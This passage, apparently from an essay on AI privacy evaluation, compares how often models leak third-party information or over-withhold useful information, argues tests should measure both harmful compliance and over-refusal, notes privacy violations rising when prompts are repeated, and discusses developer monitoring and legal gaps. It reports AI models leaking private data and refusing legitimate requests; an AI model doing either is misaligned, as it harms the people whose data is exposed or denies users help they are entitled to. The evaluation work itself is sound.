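| Model | Messages that leaked | Messages that left out something useful | Messages that did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
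| Nemotron before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Trained with learned predictions | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Trained with people's comments | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

Counting only leaks would favor the model trained with learned predictions, even though it left out more useful information than before. In the table, even GPT-5.5 made at least one of the two mistakes in more than a third of its messages, so training still seems to have far to go. People agreed on whether a message leaked something only 78% of the time, so some requests near the boundary will have no settled answer.

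More capable models may not solve this on their own. Mireshghallah argues in *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* that leading models improved quickly at coding and mathematics while their scores on privacy and social reasoning stayed flat. Tamber and colleagues' results only partly support this. GPT-5.5 leaked less than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked slightly more than the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

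A test of inferences about third parties should likewise report both harmful compliance and over-refusal. Harmful compliance is the share of requests for which the model gives out something it should have withheld. Over-refusal is the share of legitimate requests that it refuses or answers too vaguely to be useful. *IDP-Bench* cannot measure over-refusal.

Graders should judge a reply by what the user could do with it, not by whether it sounds like a refusal. They should count it as harmful compliance if a model tells the salesman that it can't diagnose anyone but then lists 300 customers who repeat themselves.

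Tests of a refusal boundary should also repeat each request. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes research in which GPT-5's privacy violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after forty, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompt five times. A swindler can try again, so the share of requests that succeed at least once matters more than the average success rate.

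### What monitoring and the law have to cover

A daughter who hides that she wants her parent's house will get the same answer as one who doesn't want it. If a user asks about sixty other people's parents in separate chats, only the developer could notice, by monitoring accounts.

Monitoring also intrudes on privacy, because the developer has to keep and search conversations that contain the father's emails. The developer could limit the intrusion by counting how many different people a user asks about and having staff read only the most suspicious cases. None of this works on an open model that a swindler runs on his own computer.

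Regulators have to deal with what a bank does after it flags a customer, criminal law with the relative who empties an account, and postal and consumer authorities with a swindler's letters. The developer also can't make the daughter tell her father what she asked, and European data protection law probably doesn't apply to her private chat. The model can suggest that she talk to him, which may give him his only chance to respond.
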